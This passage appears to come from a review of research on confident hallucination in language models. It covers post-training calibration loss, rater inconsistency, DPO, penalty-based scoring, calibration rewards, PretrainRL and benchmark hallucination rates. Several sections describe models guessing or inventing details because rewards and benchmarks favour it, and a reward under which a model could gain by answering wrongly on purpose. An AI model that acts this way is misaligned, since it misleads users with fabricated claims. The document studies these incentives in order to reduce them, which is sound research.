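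In *The Alignment Paradox* (September 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues measured these probabilities in five pairs of base and post-trained models. They asked 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA and called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities (the *n*th root of the product of *n* probabilities) was at least 0.95. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

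| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Confident answers that were right, base | Confident answers that were right, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 97% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 96% | 77% |

Post-training multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35. Part of this increase occurred because the models became more confident about everything, and the number of confident correct answers also roughly doubled or tripled. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose less, by a factor of 3 to 10, but this is still a large loss of calibration. About 97% of the base models' confident answers were correct, compared with 74% to 89% after post-training.

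Two people checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493 as false. Repeated sampling produced the same wrong answer in 68% of cases. Telling one model to express uncertainty removed only 6% of its confident errors but about a third of its correct answers.

The paper's figures conflict on whether post-training also made the models less accurate. In the main comparison, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 52.3% to 41.6%, but the appendix's breakdown by question set implies that it rose from about 36% to 48%. Both sets of figures show a steep increase in confident errors, so that finding does not depend on which set is right.

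Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights and less to the chat format around each question. Their own test supports this only weakly. When they removed the chat format from three post-trained models, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. But this remaining increase was only about half of the full increase in Mistral 7B, a third in Qwen3 8B and 15% in Llama 3 8B, so most of the extra confident errors in the last two models appeared only with the chat format.

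They also followed one model, Llama 3.1 8B, through the published stages of the Tülu 3 training process:

| Stage | Confident errors | Confident answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 96% |
| After example answers | 258 | 92% |
| After preference training | 621 | 88% |
| After training on checkable tasks | 852 | 87% |

Confident errors increased at every stage, including the two that used no preferences, so rater bias cannot be the only cause. In a second series based on Mistral 7B, even the preference ratings came from an AI model.

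The measure also depends partly on the form of the answer. In the Mistral series, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after training on example answers, then rose to 655 after preference training. They fell largely because the model had begun to write longer answers in full sentences. The less predictable wording of these sentences lowered the average probability even when the model gave the name or date a high probability.

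Huang and colleagues suggest that the preference method itself adds to the problem. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each pair, its loss is:

> −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−*β*Δ)))

Here Δ measures how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and *β* is a constant. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so further training always pushes Δ higher. This happens even if the pair concerns a fact the model has never learned, in which case training can only make the model more certain, without improving its knowledge.

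They tested a version that stops the push once the gap reaches a limit, with a lower limit where the original model was less certain. After one pass over the training data, Mistral 7B made 1,591 confident errors with the limit and 1,630 without it. After eight passes, it made 1,559 with the limit and 2,409 without it, and its accuracy was 47.6% with the limit and 43.8% without. The limit mainly prevents the damage from unusually long training and leaves most of the original confident errors in place.

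### Ratings that do not reflect a stable preference

All this assumes that raters have a definite view of the answers they compare. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often do not. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, and gave different answers when asked again.

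Their evidence comes from two datasets in which the same person rated identical or similar items. PRISM contains scores for chatbot answers. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, each pair rated by one person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 17% of ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points.

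Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. Neither dataset tests whether people can spot factual errors, and a question about a birthday has a correct answer regardless of raters' preferences. But a rater who has not looked up the birthday is much like a survey respondent with no opinion, and still has to choose an answer.

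If such choices were random, they would weaken the reward for guessing without reversing it. If half of the raters in the earlier example chose at random, the improbable birth date would win 65% of comparisons instead of 80%, and its lead over the generic answer in the reward model would shrink from 1.4 points to 0.6.

However, inconsistent ratings may not be random. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the others, and leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stressful working conditions could also shift many raters' choices in the same direction. They have not yet tested this. Averaging over more raters removes random differences between them but not a bias they share, such as a preference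 for unhedged answers.

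## Reward experiments: grading that checks facts or penalises wrong guesses

When developers have a list of correct answers, they can avoid the biases of human raters by having a program check each answer against the list. The program can catch nearly every error, including those people would miss because the answer sounds persuasive. The number of points deducted for a wrong answer then determines whether guessing still improves a model's expected score.

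### The guessing threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and an error costs *L* points. An answer with a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when

> *p* > *t*, where *t* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

Most benchmarks don't penalise wrong answers, so *t* is zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that some guess then has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one of those probabilities must be above zero.

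In the earlier example, a model was 90% confident in Maren Holtby's year of birth but only 6% confident in the full date. The table shows its expected score if someone asks for one or the other:

| Penalty for an error (*L*) | Threshold (*t*) | Giving the full date | Giving the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.88 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.76 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.40 | 0.00 |

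A penalty above about 0.064 points is enough to discourage giving the full date, but the year is worth giving until the penalty reaches nine points.

A grader can set the same threshold without penalties by giving one point for a correct answer, none for an error and *t* points for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

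Kalai and colleagues found that only one of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, an answer that doesn't help the user is supposed to get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

Two OpenAI models illustrate how this scoring can mislead. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and GPT-5 mini 16.0%, so o4-mini looks better on accuracy. But o4-mini answered 76.8% wrongly and GPT-5 mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5 mini declined to answer the other 63.2%. When the instructions told both models to guess, GPT-5 mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% correct, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5 mini gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions than before but only about 6 more correct ones, so it could not have correctly answered most of the questions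 it had declined.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether a simple method of reducing hallucinations looks better under some scoring rules than others. They ran four frontier models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. For each question, the model wrote two independent answers and then judged whether they were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

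At first the questions didn't mention scoring. The table gives the percentage of questions in each category. The percentages for wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point or two.

| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Abstained, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | Abstained, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
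| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it also removed some correct answers. A developer who compares models by accuracy would therefore reject it.

The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, with thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. Stating the rule helped even without the check. At the 50% threshold, where each error loses a point, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 out of 100 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 3 and 7 points. This is good evidence that models guess because guessing is rewarded, since they had some usable information about their own uncertainty but did not act on it until they were told the scoring rule. Adding the check raised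 the four scores further, to between 17 and 55.

Telling the models that errors would not be penalised raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%, so part of its apparent lack of knowledge had been a reluctance to guess. The check now improved accuracy slightly in all four models. But the instructions ruled out abstaining, so the check now consisted of the model choosing the better of its two answers.

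The penalty itself did more than stating it to make caution worthwhile. Even when the question didn't mention the one-point penalty, the check raised every model's score, for example from 5 to 28 for GPT-5. Stating the rule lets the same model guess in a quiz and hold back where errors are serious. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym with a wrong capacity limit for a lift.

The models did not adjust nearly enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question.

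### Using the penalty as a training reward

This experiment changed only the prompts and the scoring, but developers could use the same three outcomes as a reward in training: one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining and minus *L* for an error. In theory, the model would learn to answer only when its confidence is above the threshold.

The model might learn to abstain too often. The four frontier models scored below zero with a three-point penalty, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Training could settle on declining everything before the model had learned which questions it can answer. Llama showed a milder form of this problem after Cheang and colleagues trained it to decline.

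Training with a fixed penalty for wrong answers also gives a model a single confidence threshold for answering, although the right threshold depends on the use. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any positive penalty is compatible with that ranking, so the ranking doesn't determine how confident a model should be before it answers.

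### Rewards for accurate confidence

Another approach is to have the model always answer but state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write out its reasoning, an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was:

> *R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². This maximum rises with *p*, so the model maximises its expected reward by giving its most likely answer and reporting its confidence honestly.

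With a logarithmic penalty, a model could earn more by being wrong on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honest confidence of 0.5 would average about −0.19, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a confidence of zero, would get 0. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can never exceed one point.

For Holtby's full date of birth, claiming certainty would receive an average reward of −0.88, while giving the date with 6% confidence would average 0.0036. Answering "I don't know" with zero confidence would receive 0. The reward strongly discourages unwarranted certainty but slightly favours a low-confidence guess over an abstention, so the user would see the false date along with the 6% confidence.

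Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but in two-thirds of the examples they removed one or both of the relevant ones, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They compared their reward with the usual one, which gives a point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise.

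Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by stated confidence, so a perfectly calibrated model scores 0. The last two columns show averages over six other tests, including SimpleQA, TriviaQA and mathematics.

| Training | HotpotQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, calibration error | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
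| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correct answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the usual reward, the calibration error almost exactly matched the share of wrong answers (0.37 and 37.0% on HotpotQA, 0.46 and 46.1% elsewhere), as it would if the model claimed to be certain nearly every time. The new reward corrected most of this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy.

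The new reward did not reduce the number of errors on HotpotQA, where the model was wrong on about 38% of questions with the new reward and 37% with the old one. The model's confidence also did not separate right answers from wrong ones very well (the AUC was 0.69). On the other tests, its confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average.

In one variant, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty, written with the help of DeepSeek-R1, before training it on mathematics with the new reward. This variant had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly, possibly because the fine-tuning had damaged what the model had already learned.

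HotpotQA mainly tests reading, so the experiment provides less evidence about recalling names and dates from memory. The other tests include closed-book recall, but the average also includes mathematics and science, so it doesn't show how well the method worked on recall alone. Later researchers have modified the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, and *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the right-or-wrong label with a target based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

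### Rewarding true facts before post-training

These rewards change how a model acts on its uncertainty. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried instead to change which facts the model recalls. They describe the problem as the model giving true answers a low probability and false ones a high probability, and argue that teaching it to say "I don't know" only hides this.

They attribute this to imbalanced training text. If the statement that brand A's shoes are red appears in a corpus 1,000 times more often than the statement that brand B's are blue, a model may learn to predict "red" after "shoes are" and ignore the brand. Such a model has learned the sentence template and its most common ending, but not which colour goes with which brand.

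Their method works on base models and has three steps:

1. Take a fact from a knowledge base, such as a person and their birthplace, and have the model generate its most probable answers.
2. Remove the correct answer from the list. The rest are falsehoods that the model finds likely.
3. Train the model to prefer the correct answer to these falsehoods, using DPO, while also training it to predict the correct answer in the ordinary way.

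The preferences come from the knowledge base, so no rater has to notice an error. The table gives the percentage of PopQA questions answered correctly:

| Model | Before | Ordinary training on facts | DPO only | PretrainRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 13.1 | 30.0 | 9.7 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.3 | 38.5 | 13.1 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7 | 13.4 | 15.7 | 50.2 |

DPO alone made all three models worse. Liu and colleagues explain that when the true answer starts with a very low probability, DPO widens the gap between the true and false answers by making the false one less likely instead of making the true one more likely. The ordinary training prevents this.

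The fairest comparison is with ordinary training on facts, since both methods supply correct answers. For the two Qwen models, adding the preferences raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points over ordinary training, much less than the gain over the original model. The gain over ordinary training is far larger for Llama, but ordinary training reduced Llama's accuracy, so it may have been a poor baseline.

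Much of the improvement probably comes from learning new facts rather than recalling stored ones, because many of the correct answers were not among the model's most probable candidates before training. Qwen3 4B had the right answer among those candidates for 31.6% of questions before training and 66.4% afterwards. The method also gives the model no incentive to abstain. A model that always answered would still be wrong on about 50% to 62% of the questions, just as fluently as before.

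### How often deployed models guess

Independent tests show that current models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* benchmark has 3,000 factual questions in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models answer each question once, without tools, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model guesses when it cannot give the right answer.

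In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported the rate as 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The Claude and GPT models ran at maximum effort and the Gemini models at high effort.

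A model with a high rate can still answer most questions correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 65% of the questions correctly. Its 50% rate applies only to the other 35%, so it was wrong on about 17% of all questions. Gemini 4 Argon was wrong on about 2%, but it answered only 48% correctly.

Which model is best therefore depends on the penalty. The table applies three penalties to four models, and some of the figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded results:

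| Model | Hallucination rate | Score, no penalty | Score, *L* = 1 | Score, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 46 | 42 |

The Claude models lead when there is no penalty for wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon does best with a one-point penalty, which Artificial Analysis uses for its main score on this benchmark. Both Gemini models are far ahead with a three-point penalty. All four models do better than the leading models of a year earlier, which scored only slightly above zero with a one-point penalty (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The company has since removed the questions that had become too easy.

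The guessing rate can also change much faster than the amount a model knows. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer only about 1% of questions, whereas its successors decline most of the questions they can't answer. The two tests use different questions, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

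The spread shows that a strong model doesn't have to guess half the time, but not why some models do. These models differ in their training text, rewards, size and effort settings, and comparing the finished products can't separate these causes. To isolate the effect of rewards, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in their rewards.

At least one prominent ranking now gives developers a reason to discourage guessing. Artificial Analysis' overall index weights accuracy on this benchmark at 10% and the hallucination rate at 5%. By a calculation from these weights, one more guess raises Gemini 4 Carbon's index score only if the guess has more than about a 58% chance of being right. For Claude Opus 5.5 the figure is over 80%, because the model has fewer unanswered questions left and each error raises its hallucination rate by more.

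### Claims that a checker cannot confirm

All these rewards need a source of correct answers. SimpleQA and PopQA provide one for short questions, but a biography contains many claims that no answer list covers. A developer can use an automatic fact-checker, as in FactScore, but must then decide how to score a claim when the checker finds no evidence.

Suppose the reward treats an unsupported claim as an error. If the checker accepts no false claims and finds evidence for a share *s* of the true ones, a claim with probability *p* of being true will pass with probability *ps*. Including it raises the expected reward only if *ps* is above the threshold *t*. With a penalty of one point and a checker that can confirm only 40% of true claims about obscure people, the model would get the most reward by leaving out every such claim, even when *p* is 1. A reward like this could teach a model to write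 good biographies of celebrities and almost nothing about obscure people.

If the reward instead ignores claims without evidence, it does not penalise a wrong birthday when no source gives the right one. The model would then still have an incentive to invent details about the obscure subjects on which models make the most errors.

Rewarding a whole text for its share of supported claims favours shorter answers, because accuracy can fall with length, as it did in GPT-4o's biographies. Generic statements can also raise the score. The checker may have the same weakness as human raters, since Kalai and colleagues note that language models acting as judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

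### Facts the model never learned

A penalty for wrong answers does little to prevent errors made with high confidence. A model that is 95% confident that Barack Obama was born in Chicago will output that answer under any penalty below 19 points.

Partial knowledge also makes it harder to decide when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues, announcing the work for OpenAI, give the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply abstain, while a model with a little has to assess whether that is enough to answer.

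Even perfect calibration would not supply a missing fact such as Holtby's birthday. A model trained with a suitable penalty could answer only "1934", or abstain. To give 9 November, it would need to learn the date from further training, as in PretrainRL, or read it in a document. If no available source contains the answer, as with the birthday of someone who has never made it public, the best a model can do is abstain.
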